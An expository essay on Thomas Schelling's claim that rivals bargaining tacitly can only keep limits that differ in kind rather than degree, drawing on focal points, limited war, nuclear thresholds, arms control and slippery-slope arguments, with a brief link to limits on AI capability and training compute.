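# Differences in kind and differences of degree in tacit bargaining

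## Tacit bargaining and the claim that limits must differ in kind

In tacit bargaining, rivals reach an understanding through their conduct and their expectations of each other, with little or no open negotiation. Two armies bargain tacitly when both stop at the same river without exchanging a message, and so do two governments when each stops testing a weapon for as long as the other does. A limit is a boundary on conduct that rivals observe because each expects the other to observe it, or to retaliate against anyone who crosses it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people reach such understandings and used the explanation to argue that rivals who cannot negotiate openly can settle only on a limit that differs in kind from the alternatives, such as "no gas" in a war, and not on one that differs only in degree, such as "some gas".

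The claim matters for AI because the abilities of AI systems and the computing power used to train them mostly grow by degrees, so a limit on either is likely to be a point on a scale. If Schelling was right, rival governments or companies that cannot negotiate openly would find it hard to keep to such a limit, however sensible it is.

### Meeting without a message

Schelling starts from a case with no conflict. A man and his wife lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet, and each wants only to find the other. Guessing where his wife would like to go does not help the man, because she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on without end. They can still meet if some feature of the store stands out to each of them and each is sure the other has noticed it too. The lost-and-found counter might do, if they share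 a sense of humour and the store has only one such counter. A sign directing separated customers to the information booth would settle the matter, even if the booth suited neither of them.

Schelling called such a place a focal point, an outcome on which people's expectations converge because each sees that it stands out to the others too. An outcome stands out partly by being conspicuous, which depends on who is looking. Most people lost on a circular plain would head for the centre, but on an irregular plain only people who know some mathematics would think of the centre of gravity. Uniqueness also matters. A house may be more conspicuous than a crossroads, but on a map with several houses and one crossroads, the crossroads is the better guess because anyone who picks a house still has to choose which one. Schelling tried such puzzles on small, informal groups and found that people solved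 them far more often than they would have by chance.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, restates the idea in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every player does as well as possible given what the others are doing. The couple's problem has as many equilibria as the store has meeting places. If both expect to meet at the shoe counter, going there is the best thing either can do, and the same holds for the lifts and the front door. Knowing how much each of them wants to meet does not help predict which equilibrium they will reach. In Myerson's account of the focal-point effect, anything in the players' surroundings, history or culture that draws their attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, which gives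 them good reason to play it.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked for years on a rule that would select a single equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone, without reference to the players' surroundings, and published it in 1988. Schelling had already answered this approach in the appendices to his 1960 book. According to Myerson, he said there that any theorist could regard their own rule as self-enforcing once everybody accepted it, which would make a mathematical rule for choosing equilibria something like the sign in the department store.

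### When the parties want different things

Suppose two people parachute into unfamiliar country, each with the same map and no way to contact the other. They must meet quickly for a rescuer to find them, and both dislike walking. If they could talk, they would argue over where to meet. Since they cannot, they will probably both head for something that appears only once on the map, such as a bridge. Whoever landed nearer to it gets the shorter walk. The other may know that he has the longer walk, but he has no way to make a counteroffer. The result may even be bad for both. If they landed close together but far from the bridge, each will walk a long way when they could have met within a few minutes of where they landed.

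One of Schelling's games has the same structure, with money as the payoff. Two players, A and B, each name heads or tails without communicating. If both say heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both say tails, A gets $2 and B gets $3. If they differ, neither gets anything. Players who choose at random will match half the time and can expect $1.25 each, less than the $2 that the less favoured player gets from any match. So if heads is the more obvious choice to both players, B does well to say heads, even though B would prefer that both said tails.

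Being able to communicate can be a disadvantage in bargaining. If a parachutist broadcasts his position and adds that his receiver is broken, he can wait for his partner to come to him. The partner gains nothing by protesting to someone who cannot hear, so he must do all the walking.

Schelling then replaces the parachutists with two military commanders. Each holds one point on a map, wants as much of the surrounding land as he can get, and wants to avoid a fight. Each must order his troops to occupy a line without knowing what the other has ordered. The armies clash if the lines overlap, and Schelling stipulates that they also clash if the lines leave empty ground between them, so only matching lines are safe. If the map shows a river, a commander may think its course unfair to him and still send his troops to the bank, because he can think of no other line that his opponent is likely to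 choose.

### Why war and arms races pose the same problem

Real wars have something of this structure whenever both sides would rather accept a disappointing result than let the fighting spread. In a limited war, both sides hold back some of their weapons or leave some places and targets alone, which requires limits that both recognise. These limits are hard to negotiate because enemies have difficulty communicating once a war has begun, and a government that offers to talk may worry that its enemy will think it is eager to give way.

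A government may also have a tactical reason to refuse to discuss limits in advance. In Schelling's Cold War example, the United States was more willing to answer a local attack with atomic weapons the more confident its leaders were that the exchange would stay limited. Soviet leaders knew this, so they could make an atomic response less likely by refusing to discuss limits. The risk was that the two sides would enter a war without agreed limits. Similarly, a passenger on an aircraft might refuse to discuss where to meet after a parachute jump so that his companion would be more careful with the plane.

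Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define tacit bargaining between states as one state's attempt to influence another's policy through its own behaviour instead of through diplomatic exchanges. They count this as bargaining rather than coercion because the outcome requires some voluntary cooperation from both sides. Their examples include a tariff imposed in reply to another country's trade barriers, and a state at war that refrains from bombing nonmilitary targets in the hope that its enemy will do the same. They also point out that states rarely rely on action alone or on formal talks alone. The theory still applies when states combine the two, and it becomes more relevant as the share of action grows.

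Schelling thought that the United States and the Soviet Union already had a good deal of arms control of this kind. His essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (autumn 1960, reprinted in *Daedalus* in 2005) lists some examples. Patrolling bombers on each side apparently kept to certain lines, neither side jammed the other's military communications, and both had stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time without a signed agreement. Neither government had a right to inspect the other, so neither could be certain that the other had stopped testing. Such doubts are common in arms races. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) name four sources: states deliberately misrepresent their intentions, have imperfect intelligence about each other, misinterpret what they see, and do not fully control what their own side does.

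### How a limit holds without a court

A buyer can sue a seller who breaks a contract, but no court has the power to make rival states comply with a limit, so a limit between them has to be self-enforcing. Each side keeps to it because, given how it expects the other to behave, it would be worse off breaking it.

Myerson gives a simple model of how a shared expectation can enforce ownership. Two people stand near a valuable object, and each must decide whether to claim it or defer, without knowing what the other will do. Someone who claims it alone gains 99. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If both defer, neither gains anything. Suppose everyone expects the first person to claim. The second then does best to defer, since she would lose 1 by claiming, and the first does best to claim. He effectively owns the object, although nobody protects his ownership. If everyone expected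 the second person to claim instead, she would own it just as securely.

If they share no expectation, they can still play an equilibrium in which both behave alike. Each claims with a probability of 99 per cent and gains nothing on average, because a 1 per cent chance of winning 99 only balances a 99 per cent chance of losing 1. Together they therefore do much better with a recognised owner, whichever of them it is. Myerson argues that this kind of reasoning helps to explain international boundaries, among other things.

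In that game the person who ignores the expectation suffers for it immediately. Rivals in an arms race have a harder problem, because the one who cheats may gain at first. Schelling answers that many agreements hold only because the parties expect to deal with each other again, and those later dealings are worth more to them than cheating now. Myerson gives a numerical example in a set of notes on the book. Two players meet twice, and each time they choose to be friendly or aggressive. In the first meeting, each gets 3 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive, but an aggressive player facing a friendly one gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If they met only that once, both would be aggressive. In the second meeting, each gets 5 if both are friendly and 2 if both are aggressive, and a lone aggressor gets only 4, so neither player wants to attack a friendly partner. Suppose both players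 are friendly until someone is aggressive, and aggressive from then on. A player who cheats in the first meeting gains 2 there, getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 3 in the second, getting 2 instead of 5, so neither has reason to cheat.

Parties who don't expect to deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes create a series of dealings by dividing a single bargain into parts. Schelling imagines two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives the same. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and whoever would pay first can foresee that temptation. If they pay in small alternating instalments, neither ever has more than one instalment at risk.

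Limits in war depend on the same kind of calculation. Schelling notes that during the Korean War, no law obliged China to retaliate if American forces deliberately crossed the Yalu, the river on its frontier with North Korea. Nor would China have lost any legal right by letting an occasional crossing pass. The river mattered because both sides treated it as a line, and because a side that crossed it had to reckon with the other's response. Schelling calls such limits "legalistic" rather than legal because they look like rules of law, but their authority comes from each side's recognition that the other acknowledges them. A government that breaks a limit risks losing it altogether, and the two sides may not find another in time, or one that suits that government as well. Breaking it may also weaken the remaining limits, since it is evidence that they cannot be taken for granted.

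### The wording and reach of the claim

Schelling's main statement of the claim is on page 75 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, in the third chapter, which was first published as *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* in the March 1957 issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. He argues that agreements reached tacitly, or through partial or haphazard negotiation, need terms that are "qualitatively distinguishable from the alternatives" and "cannot simply be a matter of degree", because nothing marks off one point on a scale from the points beside it. He adds that the parties must be ready to let the situation itself constrain the outcome, since the only limit on which their expectations can meet may favour one side or be a nuisance to both.

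Schelling does not always put the claim so strongly. Two pages later he describes the problem of limiting war as belonging to a "lumpy, discrete world", in which qualitative differences are easier to recognise than quantitative ones. A person could accept that and still think a limit of degree is sometimes possible. But in the book's appendix on nuclear weapons he again writes that limits of this sort "have to be qualitative and discrete". He also uses "must" in the *Daedalus* essay, where he extends the claim from fighting to the arms race. He argues there that a tacit halt to all nuclear tests is much more likely to last than a selective one, in which each government would choose for itself which explosive yields and altitudes to give up. The two governments would be unlikely to choose the same restraints, or different ones that both regarded as equivalent.

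The claim as he states it on page 75 concerns rivals who communicate badly or hardly at all. He thinks that focal points also influence open bargaining, where people who could settle on any figure often settle on a round number or an even split, but he expects their influence to be weaker there and allows that the focal points themselves might be different once the parties can speak. The chapter opens by comparing limited war with jockeying in a traffic jam and with getting along with a neighbour to whom one does not speak, and his discussion of limited war ends with a single sentence suggesting that the claim also holds for restrained competition in every field.

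Schelling wrote that his analysis gives no strong new sense of how likely enemies are to reach a tacit agreement, but that it does give a better idea of where to look for the terms. He thought the Korean War, which the belligerents had kept within bounds, and the Second World War, in which they had not used gas, were more persuasive evidence that a war can stay limited than anything in his own argument.

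## What counts as a difference in kind

In ordinary speech, two things differ in kind when they are of different sorts, and in degree when one has more of something than the other. Schelling's examples of workable limits are harder to sort. They include a coastline, the line between nuclear weapons and all others, a complete ban on gas, and a fifty per cent share, which is plainly a point on a scale. The meaning of the claim that tacit limits must differ in kind therefore depends heavily on which example one takes as the model. If it is the coastline, the claim is very strict and probably false, but if it is the fifty per cent share, the claim rules out much less than it seems to.

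### A physical break

The clearest cases are places where the physical world changes abruptly. At the end of the Chinese civil war, the Communists held the mainland and the Nationalist government held the island of Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. Schelling thought the strait between them made a stable line possible, both because water is hard to attack across and because an island is a single unit with a conspicuous edge. If the Nationalists had given up part of the island, or kept part of the mainland, neither side could have told from the terrain where the next advance would stop. On land, an army can advance another mile and leave its enemy unsure how far it intends to go. An army can't cross a strait in such small steps, so the other side would recognize an attack across it as the end of the understanding.

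A physical break is not much help in tacit bargaining if there are several like it. The two commanders in Schelling's map puzzle could have stopped at a road that divided the land less arbitrarily than the river, but the map has many roads and only one river.

Rivals can also settle on a line where there is no physical break. Schelling thought that the armies in Korea had two strong candidates for a stopping line, the 38th parallel and the "waist" of the peninsula. The parallel follows no physical feature. The waist is a real feature, but the peninsula narrows gradually towards it and then widens again, so the land just north of it is much like the land just south. The waist stands out because the peninsula is narrowest there. Schelling still expected both sides to understand that an army withdrawing to the waist did not necessarily intend to withdraw any farther.

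### A category that the effects do not explain

Nuclear weapons are the hard case for the view that a limit must follow some difference in what the weapons do. By the late 1950s, engineers had designed nuclear weapons small enough for ground troops with modest equipment to use, along with nuclear depth charges and nuclear rockets for aircraft to fire at other aircraft. Some planners concluded that an accurate nuclear weapon with a small explosive force was just another form of artillery.

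Schelling answered the planners in Appendix A of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He agreed that the characteristics of the weapons no longer gave much reason, if any, to treat them as special in a limited war. But he thought the planners were wrong to focus on what the weapons do to a target, because a limit depends on what each side expects the other to treat as a limit. A distinction that is "psychic, perceptual, legalistic, or symbolic" can serve as a limit as well as a physical one can. He pointed out that the planners' argument would also rule out any distinction between Russian and Chinese soldiers, or between land a hundred miles north and land a hundred miles south of the Soviet border with Iran, although everyone agreed that those distinctions mattered in keeping a war limited.

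Schelling (2005), in his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, noted that by the end of the Eisenhower administration in January 1961, engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives. Governments still classified bombs by type rather than explosive force, and small nuclear weapons were as much under what Schelling called the "curse" as large ones.

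He had made the comparison more concrete in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). He asks whether anyone would expect two enemies to observe a weight limit on TNT bombs, whether at one ton, ten tons or fifty. He also asks why a one-kiloton nuclear bomb, which has the force of a thousand tons of TNT, should be so different from the same force of high explosive dropped in a single attack. He answers only that it is different and that everybody knows it.

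Schelling somewhat overstates the point when he writes that the distinction is not physical. A nuclear weapon takes its energy from atomic nuclei and a conventional one from a chemical reaction, and nuclear weapons also give off radiation. The neutron bomb, a design that American officials debated in the early 1960s and again in the 1970s, would have killed people with neutrons at distances where its blast and heat were fairly moderate. But because nuclear and conventional yields overlap, destructive power does not explain where the line falls. A planner who cared only about destruction would have drawn it at some yield. Physically, a bomb is either nuclear or not, so two enemies who agree on nothing else can probably agree on whether somebody has used a nuclear one.

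Schelling explains the line by tradition. Bows and arrows also kill and maim, but everybody expects an army that has them to use them when they are useful. Governments had come to share an expectation that nuclear weapons might go unused even where they offered a tactical advantage. The limit rests entirely on this expectation, so governments can strengthen or weaken it. Schelling suggested in Appendix A that a programme of earth-moving with "nuclear dynamite" in poor countries would weaken the distinction. An agreement to suspend nuclear tests, or even a long public discussion of one, would probably reinforce it. He also thought that a single use in a limited war might permanently discredit the limit. A recognised category is therefore more fragile than a coastline, whose position doesn't depend on what governments say.

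Nationality works in much the same way. Schelling observes that a single company of American infantry in Israel would have looked like a greater act of participation in a war than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts. This holds even though an economist could argue, often correctly, that soldiers and equipment are interchangeable in their effects on a military campaign. In Korea, the rule was that Chinese bombing raids had to start from North Korea. Aircraft flying from Manchuria kept to it by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their American targets. The landing made little military difference, but it put the raid in the permitted category.

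### None against some

Part of the strength of "no gas", Schelling's best-known example, comes from the word "no", and not only from gas being a recognised category. In the passages that Isegoria reproduces, he lists other rules that armies might have followed, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only in projectiles, or only after a warning. Several might have made sense, and many might have been more even-handed. But an enemy who had to guess the rule without discussion could not have known which to pick, and each rule raises further questions. Schelling makes the same point about nuclear weapons. A rule that allows them only against troops in the field leaves open how close to a village one may fall, and a rule that allows them only in desperate situations leaves open how desperate the situation must be. Once a government has made an exception for one bridge on the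 Yalu, it can find a second target that is almost as compelling.

Zero has this advantage even for things that come in amounts. In the French war in Indochina, the United States supplied equipment but no combat troops. Schelling thought in 1960 that it could have added air support and made clear that this was all it was adding, because sending no ground troops is easy to recognise. It would have been harder to convey that it would send a certain number of ground troops and then stop. In his Nobel lecture, he mentioned that people sometimes compared the rule against small nuclear weapons to a recovering alcoholic's rule against "one little drink". The alcoholic's rule makes sense even if one drink is harmless in itself, because there is no obvious place to stop after it.

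Zero also does not depend on the unit of measurement. Using no gas is the same limit whether people count gas in shells or in tons, but a limit of ten tons is a round number only for people who count in tons.

But the parties still have to agree on what is banned. The words "no gas" do not settle whether the rule covers tear gas, which police use on crowds. "No intervention" is even less clear. According to Schelling, the United States always warned its military aid personnel to avoid anything that might look like combat, and officials who considered helping the besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 thought that reconnaissance flights would count less as intervention than bombing. This comparison suggests that intervention is partly a matter of degree, with a fairly clear case at each end and disputed cases between them.

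Even the nuclear category has a boundary of this sort. Engineers proposed using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, and a scheme in the 1970s would have generated electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. Because these explosions would not have been attacks, a rule against nuclear weapons in war would have allowed them, while a rule against all nuclear explosions would not. American arms controllers unanimously rejected the electricity scheme, and Schelling recalls that they did so without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state. As far as he could tell, they wanted people to keep regarding every nuclear explosion as bad, including the useful ones. They were protecting the category by making it much broader than the conduct they feared.

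### Why an exact limit can still be arbitrary

A disputed edge is a case of vagueness, which philosophers often illustrate with the paradox of the heap. Removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough of them one by one leaves no heap. "Close to a village" and "desperate" are vague in the same way, so a government can always argue, perhaps correctly each time, that the next step is too small to matter.

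Vagueness is only part of the case against limits of degree, and limits in kind can be vague too. A ban on bombs heavier than ten tons is an exact limit of degree, while "no intervention" is a vague limit in kind. Governments can cure vagueness by naming a figure, but that does not give a rival any reason to expect that figure over another. Schelling thought tacit bargainers lacked such a reason. In Appendix A he says expressly that qualitative limits are needed for more than making violations easy to recognise. A stable limit has to be one that both sides would see as the limit, so that crossing it is a dramatic act.

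### Points on a scale that stand out

Schelling's examples from open bargaining are mostly numerical. A car salesman whose calculated lowest price is $2,507.63 is, in his phrase, "fairly pleading to be relieved of $7.63". When governments argued over how to pay for UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, they considered many formulas and settled on a flat 1 per cent of each country's gross national product. Several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East converged on an equal division within a few years of the Second World War. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold there. If he retreats to 49, the other side will conclude that he is still conceding and wait for him to concede more.

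Schelling treats 50 percent as different in kind from 49, although only one percentage point separates them. He writes that prominence, uniqueness, simplicity, precedent or some rationale can make an outcome "qualitatively differentiable from the continuum of possible alternatives", and that a mediator's suggestion can do the same. In this usage, a single point on a scale can have a distinct quality because of how it compares with its neighbours, even if they are all the same category of thing. He even allows in Appendix A that a parallel of latitude, the international date line or the north pole might serve as a limit where no more natural one is available.

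This affects how one reads Schelling's objection to limiting the size of nuclear weapons. He argues that no particular size, distance or amount of use is so much more plausible than the others that both sides would fix on it. He does not argue that quantities can never serve as limits. Someone could accept his claim about these scales and still find a point on another scale that stands out. So although Schelling writes of kind and degree, his argument depends mostly on whether a point stands out from the others.

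More limits of degree qualify under this reading, but not every round number does. Roundness does not help much when several round numbers are equally good. Schelling asks why a government that has used ten nuclear weapons should not use eleven, or twenty, or a hundred. Three of those four figures are round, and so are all of his imaginary weight limits for TNT bombs. An equal split has fewer competitors, but the parties must first agree on what they are splitting. Schelling notes that a committee may divide costs one way if its staff supply figures for national income and another way if they supply figures for the balance of payments. The existing level of something is unique at any given moment, but it can guide rivals only if both know what it is.

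Schelling's claim could also be circular. If any point on which rivals settle counts as one that stood out, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. He seems to have seen the problem, because he proposed a way to test for prominence separately. Each member of a group writes out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons without consulting the others. The limits can be as detailed as they like and can refer to size, targets, frequency of use, who may use the weapons, or anything else. They win a prize only if all of them write the same limit, so nobody has a reason to propose a wise or fair one unless the others will propose it too. Schelling predicted that people who wrote simple, all-or-none limits would match others, and that people who wrote anything else would match few or none. He added that the exercise would not prove that such limits are stable in war, only that words like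 "simple" and "obvious" can have a meaning that an outsider can check.

### Saliencies and rungs

Later work on escalation kept the idea of standing out and called it "saliency". Richard Smoke's *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977) uses five historical cases to study how limited wars grow. Kirkus Reviews quotes Smoke's definition of escalation as "an action that crosses a saliency which defines the current limits of a war". The definition also requires that the actor cannot know the full consequences, including whether the enemy's reaction will lead to actions that cross more saliencies.

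On this definition, a small act can be escalation if it crosses a line that both sides had been observing, but a heavier bombardment within the war's current limits is not, however many people it kills. The definition doesn't require a saliency to separate two categories, so a conspicuous number could presumably qualify. The word "current" allows for a war in which the belligerents cross one line and then stop at another. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, was looking for a further line of this kind in 1962, when he proposed that even a major nuclear attack on an enemy's homeland might be confined to military targets and spare the cities. Many people had assumed that there was nothing between a small, restrained war and unlimited destruction.

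In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn, a strategist who wrote before Smoke, arranged conflict on an escalation ladder of 44 rungs, rising from "ostensible crisis" to "central war". The metaphor is useful because rungs are both separate and ordered. Two stages of a conflict can likewise be different in kind while one is worse than the other. But a ladder with 44 rungs also suggests how finely a conflict can be subdivided. Although an analyst looking at the diagram can tell the twentieth rung from the twenty-first, two governments at war might not both notice the difference, or each expect the other to notice it.

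### Three strengths of the claim

The claim also varies in strength. In its strongest form, which Schelling's words "require" and "cannot" suggest, rivals who bargain tacitly can settle only on a limit in kind. If "in kind" means a boundary between recognised categories, one lasting tacit limit at a mere point on a scale would refute this form. The 38th parallel is an ambiguous counterexample, because it was a line of latitude that had already served as the border between the two Korean states before the war. If "in kind" means only that the limit stands out, a counterexample would have to be a tacit limit at a point that nobody had any special reason to notice. Such cases are hard to establish, because an observer who knows where the rivals stopped can usually find something special about the place. The claim is worth testing only if one decides beforehand what will count as standing out.

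A weaker form holds that limits in kind work more often than limits of degree. Schelling's remark about a "lumpy, discrete world" fits this version better. Neither a single exception nor a few famous successes can settle whether it is true, because that depends on how often rivals tried each type of limit and failed, and failed attempts at tacit limits may leave little trace. Cause and effect may also run in both directions, since a limit that has lasted for decades will tend to look like a difference in kind, whatever it looked like at the start. Nuclear weapons went unused partly because people saw them as different, and the longer they went unused, the more different they seemed. In 1964 President Johnson cited nineteen years without nuclear use as part of what made any decision to use these weapons so grave.

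Schelling does not claim that rivals who find a limit in kind will keep to it, and several of his examples count against that claim. In Korea, the 38th parallel, the waist and the Yalu River were all conspicuous, so conspicuousness could not determine which would hold. China crossed one of the clearest lines available, nationality, when it sent its army into the war. Schelling thought it did so mainly because it needed to stop the Americans from conquering the whole of Korea. A government may also cross a line to get rid of it. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told the National Security Council that it should break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. Schelling warns that an official who feels that way may deliberately breach a limit when little is at stake, so that it will not be in the way later.

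## Schelling's argument, premise by premise

Schelling gives his reasons for the claim on pages 67 to 77 of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He works most of them out for open bargaining, in which people haggle over a price or a wage, and then applies them to enemies who can barely communicate. Schelling does not number his steps, but his reasoning amounts to five premises:

1. Most bargains have a range of outcomes that both parties prefer to no agreement. At any point in that range, at least one party would give more ground rather than lose the agreement, and the other party often knows it.
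2. Bargaining therefore ends only at a point from which neither party expects the other to retreat.
3. The parties' expectations converge only on a point that stands out from the alternatives.
4. Points along a continuum do not stand out from their neighbours.
5. A party that retreats to a point that does not stand out leads its opponent to expect further retreat.

He concludes that rivals who bargain tacitly cannot settle on a limit that differs from the alternatives only in degree.

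Suppose an army is retreating across the map from Schelling's puzzle about the two commanders. If it withdraws to the river, the enemy can expect it to make a stand there. If it withdraws to a field two miles past the river, the enemy has no particular reason to think it will defend that field rather than the next one. The river also helps the advancing army, which can push its opponent back that far without seeming to want all the territory. If it crosses the river, the defenders may conclude that no retreat will satisfy it, and fight.

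Schelling's negotiator is in the same position as the army. He could retreat from 60 per cent to 50 and hold there, but he could not hold at 49. At 50 he can meet a demand for more by asking "If not here, where?", and his opponent has no obvious answer. Once he drops to 49, he has passed the point where that question would help him, and his opponent can ask why he won't take 48.

In Schelling's written puzzles, each player answers once and cannot retreat, so success depends only on whether the players' expectations converge. Armies and negotiators can see each other retreat, so they also have to consider what each retreat suggests about the next.

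### Other ways for bargaining to end

The first premise comes from *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), which became the second chapter of the book. Schelling writes that if both parties know the range of acceptable outcomes, there is "no resting place", because every point in the range is one from which somebody would have retreated. Yet people do reach agreements, which he explains by the tactics they use to bind themselves. He says little in the essay about outcomes that stand out.

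In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. If the seller knows this and would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the bargaining is over. The price doesn't need to stand out, since a bet on $16,037 would have worked just as well.

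Rival governments have no court to enforce a bet that would bind them to a position, but Schelling describes other ways to make a commitment. Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 an hour can persuade their members that the employer could easily pay $2, so that the leaders would lose their posts if they settled for much less. A buyer can send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time.

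Schelling thought that convincing commitments usually "have to be qualitative rather than quantitative". A union would find it hard to hold out for $2.07½, because the employer could ask why it would not accept $2.02¼. It could hold out for $2.07½ more easily if a profit-sharing or cost-of-living formula produced that figure. A limit of degree can therefore hold even at an odd number, if the number follows from a rule that both sides recognise.

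Bargaining can also end at an unremarkable point because one party will give up nothing more. A government might prefer war to losing another ten miles of territory, wherever those ten miles begin. Schelling's first premise allows for this, since it covers only the range in which both parties prefer agreement. But a rival seldom knows exactly where that range ends, and a government at its true limit may sound much like one that is bluffing.

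### Numbers that stand out

50 per cent is itself a point on a scale, so the fourth premise can be true of most such points but not all. The argument therefore still allows some limits of degree.

Another objection to the third premise is that people settle on equal shares because they are fair rather than conspicuous. Schelling replies that people can agree on an equal split without talking. When he asked people to claim part of $100, on the condition that their claim and another player's did not add up to more than $100, 36 out of 40 claimed $50. He suggests that fairness works partly by drawing attention to one outcome. But the results don't distinguish between the two explanations, since $50 is both the fair share and the conspicuous one. They show only that an equal split can coordinate people, which is enough to cast doubt on a strict reading of the fourth premise.

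A figure may also stand out because of precedent. Schelling observed that a strike settlement or an international debt settlement often sets a pattern for later negotiations, even where the earlier case has little logical bearing on the new one. A wage rise of 3.7 per cent is not a distinctive number in itself, but if one large employer has just granted it, other employers and unions may all have it in mind.

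Somebody can also announce a figure. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two players must choose the same one of five letters, but the prizes for each letter differ between them. One player proposes R, his best letter, just before the organiser forbids further talk. The other may dislike R, but it is now the only letter that either has mentioned, so she does best to choose it. A rival proposal would weaken R, but Schelling adds that even an objection might not remove it from consideration, because objecting would prove that she had heard the proposal.

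A government could do the same with a quantity. If it states publicly that it will keep no more than 37 aircraft at a base as long as its rival does likewise, 37 becomes different from 36 and 38. The rival may not believe the promise, but it no longer has to guess which figure the government has in mind. The announcement is one-way communication and requires no negotiation. Schelling's claim on page 75 covers agreements reached through "partial or haphazard negotiation", so he cannot dismiss such announcements as a different kind of bargaining.

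Another problem with numerical scales is that several points may stand out at once. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 have to divide a $25 tax without talking. Most people divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling cluttered the question with details about family size and spending habits, most divided it equally. Two governments arguing over the size of their forces could choose between equal numbers, numbers in proportion to population, and the numbers they already have, and each would probably find reasons to prefer whichever suited it.

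### Whether one retreat predicts another

Schelling's fifth premise is about the evidence a concession gives. In the 1956 essay, he says that a concession moves a negotiator closer to his opponent's position and also changes the opponent's estimate of the negotiator's firmness. The negotiator therefore needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of his original position that makes the concession look consistent with it. An opponent who wants a moderate concession may help him find an excuse.

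A simple example shows when the premise is likely to be true. Suppose a hundred negotiators start by demanding 60 per cent. Fifty of them will give up one point in each round for as long as their opponents hold out. The other fifty will do the same, but each has a floor below which he will not go. If all fifty floors are at 50, a negotiator who has just reached 50 has an even chance of stopping there. One who reaches 49 must have no floor, so his opponent should wait for further concessions.

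Now suppose the floors are spread evenly over the ten figures from 50 down to 41, with five negotiators at each. Someone who reaches 50 has only a 5 per cent chance of stopping there, and someone who reaches 49 has about the same chance, because five of the remaining 95 will stop. An opponent would have little reason to expect a stop at any particular figure. So 50 is a better place to hold firm than 49 only if people tend to stop at 50. That tendency can sustain itself, because a negotiator who knows opponents expect people to stop at 50 has good reason to set his floor there.

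In the second case, though, a negotiator could hold at 49 by refusing to move for a round. Negotiators without floors give up a point every round, so his refusal would show that he has one. Real opponents could not be so sure, because a weak negotiator may also pause before giving way. Several refusals might still persuade them, if the negotiator can tolerate the delay.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined the same question in domestic politics. He defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where a decision you might favour makes it materially more likely that other people will later bring about one you oppose. This can happen even if there is a principled line between the two decisions. Volokh thinks the useful question is whether other people are likely to draw the line there, which is close to Schelling's concern with what each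 side expects of the other.

Volokh argues that a first step would be unlikely to lead to a second if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and had single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when each voter has a favourite point on the scale and likes other points less the farther they lie from it on either side. Under these conditions, a policy that was unpopular before the first step would remain unpopular after it. Anyone who predicts a slide therefore has to identify what would cause it. Volokh lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible: registration would tell the government which homes to search, and it might supply legal grounds for searching them.

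Some of his other mechanisms are closer to Schelling's subject. People may ignore a small change because it doesn't seem worth their time, or tolerate it because they don't want to look petty or extreme. His example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. A series of such changes may meet less resistance than a single large one. A rival could exceed a numerical limit in the same way, by amounts too small to justify a confrontation. The limit would then erode because the defender never thought any one step was worth resisting, regardless of what the rival believed about the defender's resolve.

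Volokh also explains political momentum. Legislators do not know exactly how strong a lobby is, so they treat its record as evidence. When Congress passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, over the opposition of the National Rifle Association, some legislators could conclude that the association was weaker than they had thought and become more willing to vote against it again. This is Schelling's fifth premise in another setting, except that the loser gave way on a distinct law rather than at an unremarkable point on a scale. So a retreat across a clear line can also suggest further retreat. A distinguished point helps only because it gives the opponent a reason to think the retreat will stop there.

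According to Volokh, legislators can avoid the effect by pairing a new gun control with the relaxation of an existing one, so that neither side looks like the loser. Two rivals might move to a number that doesn't stand out in the same way, by each giving something up at the same time. Neither would then have much reason to see the other's concession as weakness. Such trades are hard to arrange when the rivals can't talk, although one of them can offer a first step and wait.

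Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, point out that actions in law, ethics and public policy usually require a justification. A slippery slope in these fields therefore involves the reasons people give as well as the things they do, which fits Schelling's remark about excuses. If an army withdraws two miles because the ground is a marsh, that reason doesn't apply beyond the marsh. But if it withdraws because those two miles are not worth a battle, the enemy can apply the same reason to the next two.

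The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, an instalment of Volokh's serialised article, argues that intermediate rules may also be too burdensome to apply. The United States Supreme Court once came within one vote of abandoning the rule that obscenity lacks free-speech protection, partly because judges found the test for obscenity difficult to apply. A rule that allowed gas only in defence would have the same weakness, but one that set an exact figure would not.

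### The dispute over reputation

Political scientists disagree about whether governments judge an opponent by its past retreats. Schelling thought they could. In the 1956 essay he notes that a negotiator who will face the same opponent again can refuse to concede on the ground that the opponent would think him weaker in their other dealings. By this reasoning, a government may defend something of little value to protect its reputation.

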